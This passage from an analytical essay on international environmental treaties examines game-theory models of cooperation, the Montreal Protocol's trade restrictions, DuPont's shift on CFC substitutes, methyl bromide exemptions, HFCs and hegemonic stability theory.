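The same estimate put the benefit at $3,575 billion if the United States acted as part of the treaty. Participation by others was therefore worth about $2,200 billion to the United States. Barrett's argument works only if most of those others would also have acted without a treaty. This is plausible for rich countries with similar costs and benefits, but much less plausible for poorer ones. Barrett accepts that the real difficulty was bringing poorer countries in and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

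### Whether a norm of compliance is enough

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states keep their agreements because they accept a norm that agreements should be kept, not because they are threatened. They point out that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and that governments rarely use the ones they have, and they expect sanctions to be ineffective when used. The general record of compliance is good, and states have reasons to protect it. A government that breaks its word may find it harder to make agreements later, and one breach can encourage others.

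Finus is less impressed by the record. Observers have counted more than 300 infractions a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and customs officers regularly seize banned CFCs. But the smugglers may be evading a rule that a government is trying to enforce, so the seizures are weak evidence that states break their promises.

Barrett's theory also predicts that governments will seldom punish each other, because if a threat is credible, nobody has to carry it out. The rarity of sanctions therefore doesn't settle the question either. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed a third possibility, that states comply easily because they promise little.

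Barrett replies to Chayes and Chayes by supposing that they are right about compliance. The membership game already assumes that every signatory keeps its word, yet only two of the five countries sign, because the norm of compliance does not oblige anyone to join. Kyoto fits this reply well, since its members kept its terms but it lost the United States and Canada.

The norm does not raise the limit on full cooperation either. The worst a signatory can do by cheating is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. If b equals d, the largest number of countries that can cooperate fully is the same whether Barrett assumes compliance or makes the parties enforce it. If d is larger than b, the membership game allows slightly more cooperation, but Barrett attributes this to the fact that the membership game has only one round, not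 to the norm.

Countries can free ride even under a treaty that all of them join and obey, if negotiators have weakened the terms until every government would sign. Barrett still thinks a broad, shallow treaty can be better than a narrow, deep one for a problem like climate change, where a given cut in emissions costs less in total when more countries share in it.

### Terms that change the payoffs

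The fur seal treaty of 1911 shows how parties to a treaty can make free riding unprofitable. Seals bred on Russian and American territory, but Canadian and Japanese hunters were killing them at sea. The treaty banned hunting at sea, which left the whole harvest to Russia and the United States and gave each a reason to manage its own herd well. In return, the two countries gave Canada and Japan part of the harvest every year, which a 1957 treaty set at 15% of the pelts. Officials of any party could board another party's ship and arrest its crew if they had reasonable cause to suspect illegal hunting. If the parties could not agree on how to remedy a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty by giving nine months' notice.

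FAO considers this termination clause a strong punishment, because all four countries would lose if unrestricted hunting returned. Canada and Japan would also lose the pelts they received without sending out ships. The clause resembles Grim, and Barrett's objection to Grim applies here too, because after a breach the parties would share an interest in saving the treaty. But they had to look for a remedy before ending it, so the clause allowed a lesser penalty. Having only four parties also helped. If one country resumed hunting at sea, the other three would have been saving seals for it to kill, so their threat to stop protecting the seals was credible.

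A minimum participation clause makes a treaty depend on having a certain number of members. Several agreements on locusts and plant pests, including one between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan, end if membership falls below three. A fisheries treaty between the United States, Canada and Japan ends if any one of them withdraws.

Requiring every country to join may not prevent free riding, because if one refuses, the others will be tempted to drop the requirement. In the five-country example, suppose that the treaty takes effect only if all five sign. If that rule held, each country would have to choose between 11 and nothing, and should sign. But if one refuses, the other four can get 8 each by going ahead without it. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect. This suggests that minimum-membership clauses usually serve to assure early signatories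 that others will follow, and do not deter free riders.

Trade restrictions penalise outsiders directly. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that have not joined. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.3 in the five-country example. A country gains 1 by staying out of a treaty that will go ahead anyway. With two members, the penalty is only 0.6, so the other countries stay out. With four members, it is 1.2, so the last country joins. A treaty of two and a treaty of five are now both stable, and the task is to get from two members to five. That problem is much closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma, so a minimum participation clause could help.

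Such a tipping point can also arise without penalties. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) gives the example of equipment standards that reduce the oil that tankers discharge at sea. The more ports comply with the standards, the more a tanker owner gains by installing the equipment.

Trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them as well, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry them out. Barrett argues that Montreal's threat was credible because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. If production was going to move, members had their own reasons to refuse those countries' goods. The threat also helped with compliance. When Russia warned that it would not meet its obligations, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade. According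 to Barrett, this worked, although the treaty had not specified such a penalty.

The same method would be hard to use for climate change. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so members would have to estimate the emissions from each imported product and charge for them at the border. Montreal's parties reserved the right to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing any, and never had to use that right. Barrett doubts that a climate treaty could do without such measures, and worries that they would damage the world trading system. Even the Montreal restrictions may conflict with the trade rule against discriminating between countries, although no government had challenged them when Barrett wrote in 1999.

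Penalties alone could also be unfair to a country with little to gain from the treaty. Barrett thinks Montreal's fund for poorer countries made it fairer to threaten them with trade restrictions. But payments do not remove the need for enforcement, because somebody has to keep paying. In Barrett's view, the fund replaced the problem of getting poorer countries to cut CFCs with that of getting richer ones to contribute.

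*Who will win the ozone game?*, another game-theory analysis, is more critical of the bargain. It argues that developing countries could have used their strong position to demand larger payments, and that their ten-year grace period was a source of instability.

### Whether the trade restrictions drew states in

The restrictions were meant to bring countries into the treaty. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* quotes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who wrote that they would encourage participation and discourage CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. It is harder to show that they had this effect, because they applied from the start and there is no earlier period of the treaty to compare.

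*Using Trade Provisions* examines 647 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015. Each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15% more countries joining after a treaty took effect, after controlling for the treaty's age and length. Provisions that encouraged trade showed no such link. For example, when members of an Atlantic tuna treaty restricted imports of tuna caught by non-members' ships, Belize, Honduras, Panama and several other countries reformed their fishing practices and joined.

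This is fairly good evidence that trade restrictions can help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When the study controlled for the combined population or income of the original members, the link was roughly two fifths weaker and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Large economies may both attract new members and be more willing to write trade restrictions into their treaties. The study does not test Montreal separately, and notes that Beron and colleagues disputed in 2003 that trade restrictions made that treaty more attractive to join.

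*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the dates on which governments ratified the protocol to estimate how their decisions affected one another. In Wagner's model, the benefit of membership grows over time. Ratifications by others may make joining more attractive, which speeds up the process, or may make free riding easier, which slows it down. Barrett's basic model implies that further ratifications should make free riding easier once enough countries have signed to keep the treaty going.

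Wagner found that ratifications of the Montreal Protocol reinforced each other. Narita and Wagner explain this by governments' concern for reputation and fairness, without mentioning the trade restrictions. The finding therefore counts against applying Barrett's basic model to Montreal, but it does not show that the restrictions caused the reinforcement. It also gives some support to Chayes and Chayes. If governments joined partly because they cared how staying out would look, something like a norm influenced participation as well as compliance.

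*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extended this approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, allowing countries to differ from each other or leave. Its simulations indicate that full participation comes sooner when ratifications reinforce each other. But reinforcement can also work against a treaty. Narita and Wagner show that when the value of adopting a new clean technology depends on how many other countries will adopt it, expecting that they won't can be enough to stop it from spreading.

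### What the model leaves out

Barrett's basic model assumes that all countries are identical, which simplifies the algebra but leaves out much of what governments bargain about. Identical countries have no reason to pay each other, so the model cannot explain why the fur seal treaty shared out pelts or why the Montreal Protocol has a fund for developing countries. It also has no pushers, which want a strong treaty, or draggers, which resist one. Allowing countries to differ makes it easier to see who would join first, but FAO warns that several different treaties may then be stable, in which case the theory no longer predicts a single outcome.

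The model also assumes that every country can see what the others do. A country that can cheat in secret gains from defecting and avoids the punishment. The parties to the fur seal treaty dealt with this by searching each other's ships, but governments may be much less willing to let others inspect their weapons laboratories.

The punishments work only if the countries expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely and care about later rounds almost as much as the present one. In the 150-country case, a country that cheats gains 148 in that round and loses 149 in the next, when it must cut alone. A country that valued the next round even 1% less than the present one would cheat, so the largest treaty in Barrett's examples is also very fragile. Repetition doesn't help if a single breach could end the game, and Barrett took up such catastrophes in later work.

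The requirement that punishments survive renegotiation may be too pessimistic. It assumes that governments will always find a bargain they all prefer to carrying out the punishment. Angry or distrustful governments may fail to find one, and a government that expects this has more reason to fear punishment for cheating than the formula implies.

Finally, Barrett takes the costs and benefits as given. In the five-country example, a new process that lowered the cost of a cut from 4 to 2 would remove the reason to free ride, because each country would gain 1 by cutting, no matter what the others did.

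## The view that producers with a replacement to sell decide

Some scholars explain the Montreal Protocol by the interests of a few large producers. For many uses of CFCs, the replacement had to come from the companies that made CFCs, and they had commercial reasons to develop it or to hold it back. If these scholars are right, a treaty that restricts a product is most likely to succeed when the makers of that product expect to earn more from its replacement.

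### Who gains and who pays

Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that environmental rules work best when they benefit the firms that must obey them. They contrast two situations, each named after an economist.

In an Olsonian situation, named after Mancur Olson, a rule brings small benefits to many people and heavy costs to a few firms. Suppose banning a chemical would be worth $5 to each of 200 million people and would cost each of five firms $100 million. The total benefits would be twice the total costs. But hardly anyone will campaign for $5, while each firm could spend tens of millions on lawyers and lobbyists and still save money if it stopped the ban. If the government adopts the ban anyway, the firms will keep trying to weaken it, so Oye and Maxwell expect such rules to be unstable.

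In a Stiglerian situation, a few firms gain from regulation and many other people each pay a little. The term comes from George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. Suppose that the same five firms also own the only practical replacement, and that the ban would let each firm earn an extra $100 million by charging 200 million customers $2.50 more each. The firms will now lobby for the ban, and few customers will notice the increase. An earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (Oye and Maxwell, 1993), more bluntly described this kind of regulation as a cartel that protects the environment at the expense of consumers and of firms that wanted to enter the market.

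Where natural incentives work against regulation, Oye and Maxwell recommend compensating the powerful parties that would lose from it so that they stop resisting. The fur seal treaty did this by giving Canada and Japan a share of the pelts.

Large producers also have what Falkner calls technological power, which does not depend on lobbying. The governments that negotiated over ozone never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find CFC substitutes. They relied on chemical companies to tell them which cuts were feasible and to invest in the substitutes that would make those cuts possible. A producer could therefore delay a rule by saying that no replacement existed, or advance it by announcing one.

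### DuPont changes sides

By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) follows the company from its resistance to the ozone hypothesis in 1974 to its support for a worldwide ban. DuPont promised at the start to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, but meanwhile it argued against restrictions. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

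The company could not save the market for CFCs in spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, other consumer brands followed, and in 1978 the US government banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with more factories than they needed. This spare capacity kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade, and CFCs became a bulk product with thin margins.

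DuPont had meanwhile spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its main refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But every candidate was too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. Political pressure had also eased. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in extending the rules. In the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the research.

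DuPont reconsidered the question after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. By June 1986, sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than replaced the lost sales to aerosol makers. That month, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to work out how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer. They found that continued growth would significantly deplete it under almost every assumption they tried. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, DuPont declared its support for international limits on CFC production.

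Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's managers understood the commercial side of this decision well. They expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. These specialty chemicals were difficult to make, and each needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few competitors could follow. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs. But the substitutes had no market, and only governments could create one, by restricting CFCs. Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that DuPont also wanted the restrictions to cover as many countries as possible, to prevent leakage.

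DuPont's history rules out the simplest version of this view, because the company had candidate substitutes by 1980 and still opposed regulation for six more years. In 1986 its managers came to see regulation as more likely. Once they expected American rules, they had good reason to prefer international ones that would also bind their competitors and leave time to adapt. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted one of about 10. A replacement to sell can thus turn a producer from an opponent into a supporter, but in DuPont's case this happened only after somebody else had made restrictions look likely.

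Historians disagree about how far profit motivated DuPont. In March 1988, days after an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because the company had committed itself to substitutes in 1986. Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* gives more credit to the scientists who took the evidence to manufacturers. McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, sat on the 1988 panel himself. The ozone historian Edward Parson, cited in Gareau's *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010), also doubts that DuPont accepted the treaty to raise its profits, since the market for alternatives was risky.

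CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company had little to lose by either following the science or gambling on a new product, and the figure doesn't show which motive it had. The evidence on who gained and who lost is better. The owners of the three smallest American CFC producers had all sold them by 1989. When developing countries asked for access to the new technology in 1990, the industrial countries promised help but refused to make licensing compulsory. Oye and Maxwell would expect both outcomes from regulation that works like a cartel.

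### American and European producers

European producers still sold CFCs for aerosols, which their governments had not banned, and they exported more than American producers did. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was Britain's largest industrial firm, and its CFC exports earned foreign currency. When DuPont changed its position, European companies feared that it had made a technical breakthrough, and European Community officials speculated that American firms had secretly developed substitutes. The European industry reluctantly accepted limits, but only limits that would let output grow. Atochem, the main French producer, opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

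Falkner focuses on the years after 1987, when the parties turned a 50% cut into a complete phase-out. He finds that governments tended to take positions that suited their own producers. Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC maker, endorsed a phase-out in December 1988 and a few months later set 1995 as its target. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its sales, and it was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals. Germany then pressed its European partners to go faster. By the London meeting of 1990, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States, whose largest producer doubted this was possible, preferred 2000. The parties settled on 2000.

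Governments reversed positions more completely over the replacements for CFCs. The chemical companies had two main families to offer: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but destroy far less ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. DuPont and Atochem invested in both, while ICI put most of its effort into HFCs. In the early 1990s most European governments argued for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France argued for a later one. A few years earlier, the United States had demanded cuts in CFCs and Britain had resisted them.

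Vulnerability cannot explain this reversal, because Americans had not become less likely to get skin cancer. The companies' product lines fit it much better. But Falkner's evidence is mostly that governments and firms held matching positions, which does not show who persuaded whom. Hoechst endorsed the phase-out in response to a German parliamentary commission that had called for a 95% cut. Growing environmental campaigns across Europe also put pressure on both companies and ministers.

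The industries that used CFCs were divided as well, and some replaced them without the producers' help. European aerosol makers at first expected to switch to HCFCs. Then a few brands advertised "ozone friendly" cans that used hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, and the rest of the industry followed. Electronics firms used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and the chemical companies warned that it would be the hardest of the main CFCs to replace. In 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a cleaner derived from natural materials could replace it, and other manufacturers redesigned their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

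The CFC producers gained nothing from these changes, since they lost the customers they had hoped to sell substitutes to. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*, a set of ten case studies, reports that many American industries gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than anyone had expected. The view that producers decide is therefore too narrow, because a user can also find a way to stop using a chemical, particularly where the chemical is a small part of its process and it has its own engineers.

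Refrigeration and air conditioning fit the view better. Manufacturers in these industries worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new coolant. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. American carmakers waited so long that they were unprepared for DuPont's plan to stop making CFCs in 1994. There were 140 million cars on the road whose air conditioners might need refilling. The carmakers lobbied the US government, which had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

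### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

Sunstein holds that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives by the time of the negotiations. He attributes the industry's shift in 1986 to its progress with substitutes, although he adds that the reasons are not fully clear. Benedick, the American negotiator, wrote instead that the treaty pushed industry in directions that people had thought impossible two years earlier. If Sunstein is right, governments may have to wait until industry has found a replacement before they can agree on deep cuts, whereas Benedick's account implies that they can agree on cuts first and expect the treaty to speed up the search.

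Benedick's evidence was two press reports. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for more evidence by counting how many US patents and how many articles in a large database of journals mentioned 14 molecules each year. Experts had identified these molecules as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The study dates each patent by when the inventor applied for it.

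A rise after 1987 could simply mean that chemists were patenting more of everything, so Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. The main comparison uses the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The estimated effect of the treaty is the change in patents for the substitutes minus the change for these pollutants. Before the treaty, an average substitute appeared in about five patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more than the comparison predicts.

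A second method, called synthetic control, treats the 14 molecules as one. It builds a weighted mixture of pollutants whose history before the treaty resembles that of the substitutes, and then compares the two after 1987. The results are smaller:

| Method | Increase in patents | Increase in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 28 pollutants | About 400% | About 500% |
| Synthetic control | About 135% | About 180% |

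About 40% of the patents name more than one molecule. The first method counts such a patent once for each substitute it names, and the second counts it only once, so the second method's lower figures are probably safer. Even by those figures, work on substitutes more than doubled.

Dugoua also tested the European suspicion that companies were hiding breakthroughs. A company with a hidden invention would have had a strong reason to patent it as soon as the treaty created a market, because rivals were working on the same molecules and might patent them first. Applications should therefore have jumped in the months after September 1987. Dugoua found instead that the monthly count climbed gradually, and most of the patents that DuPont and its American competitor Allied obtained date from 1989 or later.

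This makes a large hidden stock of inventions unlikely, but some companies had a head start. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied applied for several patents that later inventors cited heavily. Pielke says DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the signing. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had not done so before, but the firms that had done so produced 57% of the patents.

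Much of the dispute comes from whether "substitute" means a known chemical, as Sunstein's claim requires, or one that industry was ready to make and use, in which case Benedick is mostly right. Chemists had known of HCFCs and HFCs for decades, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. However, in 1987 industry still lacked an affordable way to make most of the others, proof that they were not toxic, and equipment that could run on them. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

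Neither account quite fits the date when the research resumed. DuPont revived its programme in 1986, the year before the treaty, and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The company was responding to the prospect of regulation, which the negotiations and the threat of American law had made more serious. Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, compares the problem to the chicken and the egg, because nobody would develop substitutes without regulation, but many people believed that governments would not regulate without the promise of substitutes.

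Dugoua's method cannot isolate the treaty's own effect. The estimates combine the effects of the signing, ratification, the 1990 and 1992 amendments, and the national laws that carried them out, so they cannot show how much American firms would have invented if Congress had restricted CFCs without a treaty. Scientists also established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, which gave companies new reasons to expect tighter rules just as patenting began to rise. Dugoua did find sharp increases for almost all of the six molecules that had only industrial uses, which suggests that pressure from shoppers was not the main cause. This does not rule out the expectation of tighter rules as a cause, because firms that sell only to other firms can also foresee a ban.

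A smaller doubt is that the list of molecules may favour compounds that companies had already begun to work on, because 12 of the 14 come from an industry-sponsored report of December 1988, more than a year after the signing. The bias is probably modest, since only a few molecules resembled CFCs closely enough to replace them.

### Modest cuts that make deeper ones affordable

Dugoua uses these findings to revise Barrett's theory. In Barrett's 1994 models, the cost of each further cut stays the same over time, so countries can agree to do little more than they would have done alone. Dugoua suggests a model in which earlier cuts lower the cost of later ones, because firms that have to use less of a chemical learn how to do without it.

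Suppose that each of the five countries in the earlier example can make an easy cut that costs it 2 and a hard cut that costs it 4, and that either cut brings every country a benefit of 3. A country gains 1 by making the easy cut alone and loses 1 by making the hard cut alone, so at first a treaty joined by all five can include only the easy cut. Then suppose that work on the easy cut lowers the cost of the hard one to 2.5. Each country would gain 0.5 from making the hard cut whatever the others did, so the next treaty could include it.

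The history of the Montreal Protocol resembles this sequence. Companies could make much of the first 50% cut by recycling CFCs, wasting less and using substitutes suited to particular products, but refrigeration and air conditioning needed new molecules. A United Nations technical panel concluded in 1989 that the world could cut the controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000, and in 1991 that nearly all use could end between 1995 and 1997. Each time, the parties tightened the treaty the following year.

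But in the example every country would make the easy cut without a treaty, so the treaty helps only if it makes the first round of cuts more certain or more widespread. Dugoua argues that Montreal did this because its trade restrictions convinced firms that the rules would bind their competitors too. This explanation is plausible, since DuPont had abandoned its research when it saw no sign of regulation, but Dugoua does not test it separately. Patent counts also do not show how far costs fell or whether lower costs led governments to tighten the treaty. Falkner would also stress that DuPont and Hoechst had committed themselves to a phase-out before the London meeting. On his account, the companies' decisions influenced the stricter rules at least as much as the rules influenced the companies' research.

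Modest binding targets do not always start such a sequence. The Kyoto Protocol's surplus credits let its parties meet their combined target with little effort, so companies had less reason to expect that emitting carbon would become expensive.

### Methyl bromide, which nobody wanted to replace

The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting. Gareau compares its history with that of CFCs. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40% of the world total. About half of that went to strawberries in California and tomatoes in Florida. Scientists considered the gas an unusually good target because each 10% cut in its emissions could help the ozone layer as much as phasing out CFCs up to three years earlier.

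The companies that made methyl bromide had no alternative to sell. On the treaty's technical committee for the chemical, they and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. CFC producers had generally helped to find solutions when they sat on the committees for their own products. Growers of crops that relied on methyl bromide resisted too, because they feared losing sales to foreign competitors, particularly in China. This was an Olsonian situation, in which a few firms and farmers would bear the cost and everyone would share the benefit.

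The American government at first favoured a quick end to methyl bromide, as its own Clean Air Act required. In 1992 it proposed that industrial countries stop using the chemical by 2000, but France and Israel, which had large producers, objected to international restrictions, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. In 1997 they agreed that industrial countries would stop by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. To get an exemption, a country had to show only that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market, whereas an exemption for CFCs required showing that the use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society.

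The United States used this clause heavily. When other parties resisted its request in 2003, an American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported the treaty at home. Gareau reads this as a threat to withdraw. The parties eventually allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year use was supposed to end. By 2009 the United States held more than 90% of all exemptions.

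The alternatives may not have been as poor as the growers claimed. In 1998 the technical committee reported alternatives for 95% of uses, and in 2003 it judged them practical and affordable for all strawberries and tomatoes. The economist Catherine Norman calculated in 2005 that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs estimated in the American application. Other studies, paid for partly by the California Strawberry Commission, predicted that some growers would lose money and market share. If the committee was right, the alternatives existed but no powerful company stood to profit from them. In a producer-based theory, whether such a company stands to profit matters as much as whether alternatives exist.

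Methyl bromide also attracted less public concern than CFCs and its science was more disputed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a replacement to sell. The treaty also partly succeeded. The exemptions granted to the United States for 2007 came to just over 5,000 tonnes, about a fifth of what it had used in 1991. These exemptions worked rather like the compensation that Oye and Maxwell recommend for small groups that bear large losses, but they allowed further damage to the ozone layer.

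Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, are an exception in the other direction. Their replacements were imperfect, and the experts on the treaty's halon committee could not at first agree on a full phase-out. Yet industrial countries stopped making halons by the end of 1993, before they stopped making CFCs. They reused the large existing stocks and stopped releasing halons unnecessarily, for instance in tests. A treaty can therefore end production of a chemical that has no good substitute if users need very little of it and have plenty in store.

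### Replacements with a hazard of their own

A company that has invested in a replacement will want to go on selling it, even if the replacement turns out to be harmful. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs in 1990, the company told Congress that refrigeration required them and that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment. The London meeting set a voluntary end date of 2040. The parties made the phase-out binding in 1992 and later brought its end date forward to 2020, but allowed another ten years for servicing existing equipment.

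The chemical companies also did not always offer the least harmful option. Hydrocarbons work as refrigerants and do not damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers had rejected them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that used them. Germany's leading manufacturers opposed the idea until customers took it up. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators, which seriously set back Hoechst and its plans for HFCs. In the United States, safety rules on flammable coolants kept hydrocarbons out, and manufacturers who had already chosen HFC-134a had no reason to change.

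HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, for example, traps far more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Scientists had raised this concern in the late 1980s, but governments and companies were in a hurry to replace CFCs and largely ignored it. As air conditioning spread, HFC use grew enough to matter. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development's *HFC Primer* (2016) projected that by 2050 the warming effect of HFCs could equal 20–25% of the growth in carbon dioxide's warming effect since 2000.

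In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85% by the late 2040s. The Kigali Amendment extended the ozone treaty to gases that do not harm the ozone layer. Governments had dealt with the side effects of the first replacements by calling for a second set, almost thirty years after the original agreement. The delay did little lasting harm to the ozone layer, but it let equipment that depended on HFCs spread around the world.

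Work on replacements had again begun before governments agreed. *Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, 2015) reports that companies in developing countries were producing, or planning to produce, alternatives that cause much less warming. This fits the view that a replacement makes agreement easier. But many of these companies had another reason to change, because they exported air conditioners and refrigerators to rich countries, some of which were closing their markets to products containing HFCs.

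## The view that a leading power makes the treaty work

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once American regulation looked likely, and in 1987, after long resistance, European governments agreed to cuts that the United States had demanded. According to hegemonic stability theory, such cases are typical, and states cooperate when a dominant state supplies the order they need or makes them contribute to it.

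### Leaders that pay and leaders that collect

The theory began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued in his 1973 book on the Great Depression that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Before the First World War, Britain had done so by lending abroad in bad times and keeping its market open to foreign goods. By 1929 Britain was no longer able to, and the United States could have taken over but was unwilling. Kindleberger described economic stability as a public good, on which most countries try to free ride. Mancur Olson had already noted an exception, the "privileged group", in which one member gains so much from the good that it will provide it even if no other member contributes.

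Suppose a public good costs 10 to supply and is worth 12 to the largest country and 12 to all the others combined. The largest country will pay for it because it still gains 2, and the others get their 12 without paying.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated this benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others pay. If the leader in the example collects 9 from the rest, it gains 11 and they still gain 3. But a state that can collect 9 may be able to collect 15, which would leave the others 3 worse off than if nobody had supplied the good. Snidal observes that much of the theory's appeal comes from what it implies about distribution. The benevolent strand implies that weak states do well under a hegemon, but the coercive strand does not guarantee this.

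The two strands also depend on different kinds of power. A benevolent leader needs a large enough stake in the public good to provide it itself, and a coercive one needs some way to reward or hurt other states.

Critics also doubted that the theory suited trade, the subject it was invented to explain. As Gowa recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, they challenged, among other things, the premise that free trade is a public good. A country can limit the benefits of open trade to those who cooperate by shutting others out of its market. No country can withhold the ozone layer's protection from another, so environmental treaties are a fairer test of the theory than trade was.

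### Doing without a single leader

By the 1970s the United States seemed to be losing its dominance, and the theory implied that cooperation would decline with it. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, writes that American scholars argued about this for two decades before attention to the theory faded.

Snidal's main objection was that a small group of states can do what one leader did. Suppose the old leader in the example now values the good at only 8, two rising countries value it at 6 each, and the rest value it at 4 in total. No country will pay 10 alone. But if the old leader and one rising country pay 5 each, the old leader gains 3 and the rising country gains 1. If either stopped paying, the good would disappear and both would lose their gains, so each has a reason to continue. The other rising country gets 6 without paying. As in Barrett's model, a few countries pay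 and the rest free ride, but here the two that pay supply the whole good.

In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not end when a hegemon declines, but they thought his defence of the claim was unsound and offered another model to support it. The G7, a group of rich democracies that began to meet in the mid-1970s, may be an example of such cooperation. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes it as a "group hegemon" that took over the management of the world economy when the United States could no longer sustain the post-war currency system.

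Robert Keohane gave a different reason for optimism in his 1984 book *After Hegemony*. International institutions are hard to create but much easier to maintain. Once they exist, they provide information about who is complying, give members a regular place to bargain, and make cheating damage a member's reputation in later dealings. A hegemon may therefore be needed to set up an institution but not to keep it going.

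Keohane relied on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Barrett's objection applies to him too. Members that can see a violation may still prefer to forgive it.

In the original theory, cooperation decays when a leader loses interest. Snidal would expect it to continue if a few other states have enough at stake, and Keohane if the institution is still useful to its members.

### The United States in the ozone talks

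In 1987 the United States consumed about 30% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol would control, so it could not protect the ozone layer alone. But it stood to gain from its own cuts even if no other country joined it, and to that extent it resembled a leader that pays for the common benefit itself. It had already banned most CFC aerosols on its own in 1978.

Early in 1987 the State Department and the EPA called for an eventual cut of 95%. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the American government nearly asked for much less. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and the cost. By June the dispute was over whether a first cut of 20% should lead automatically to another 30%. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed the second step.

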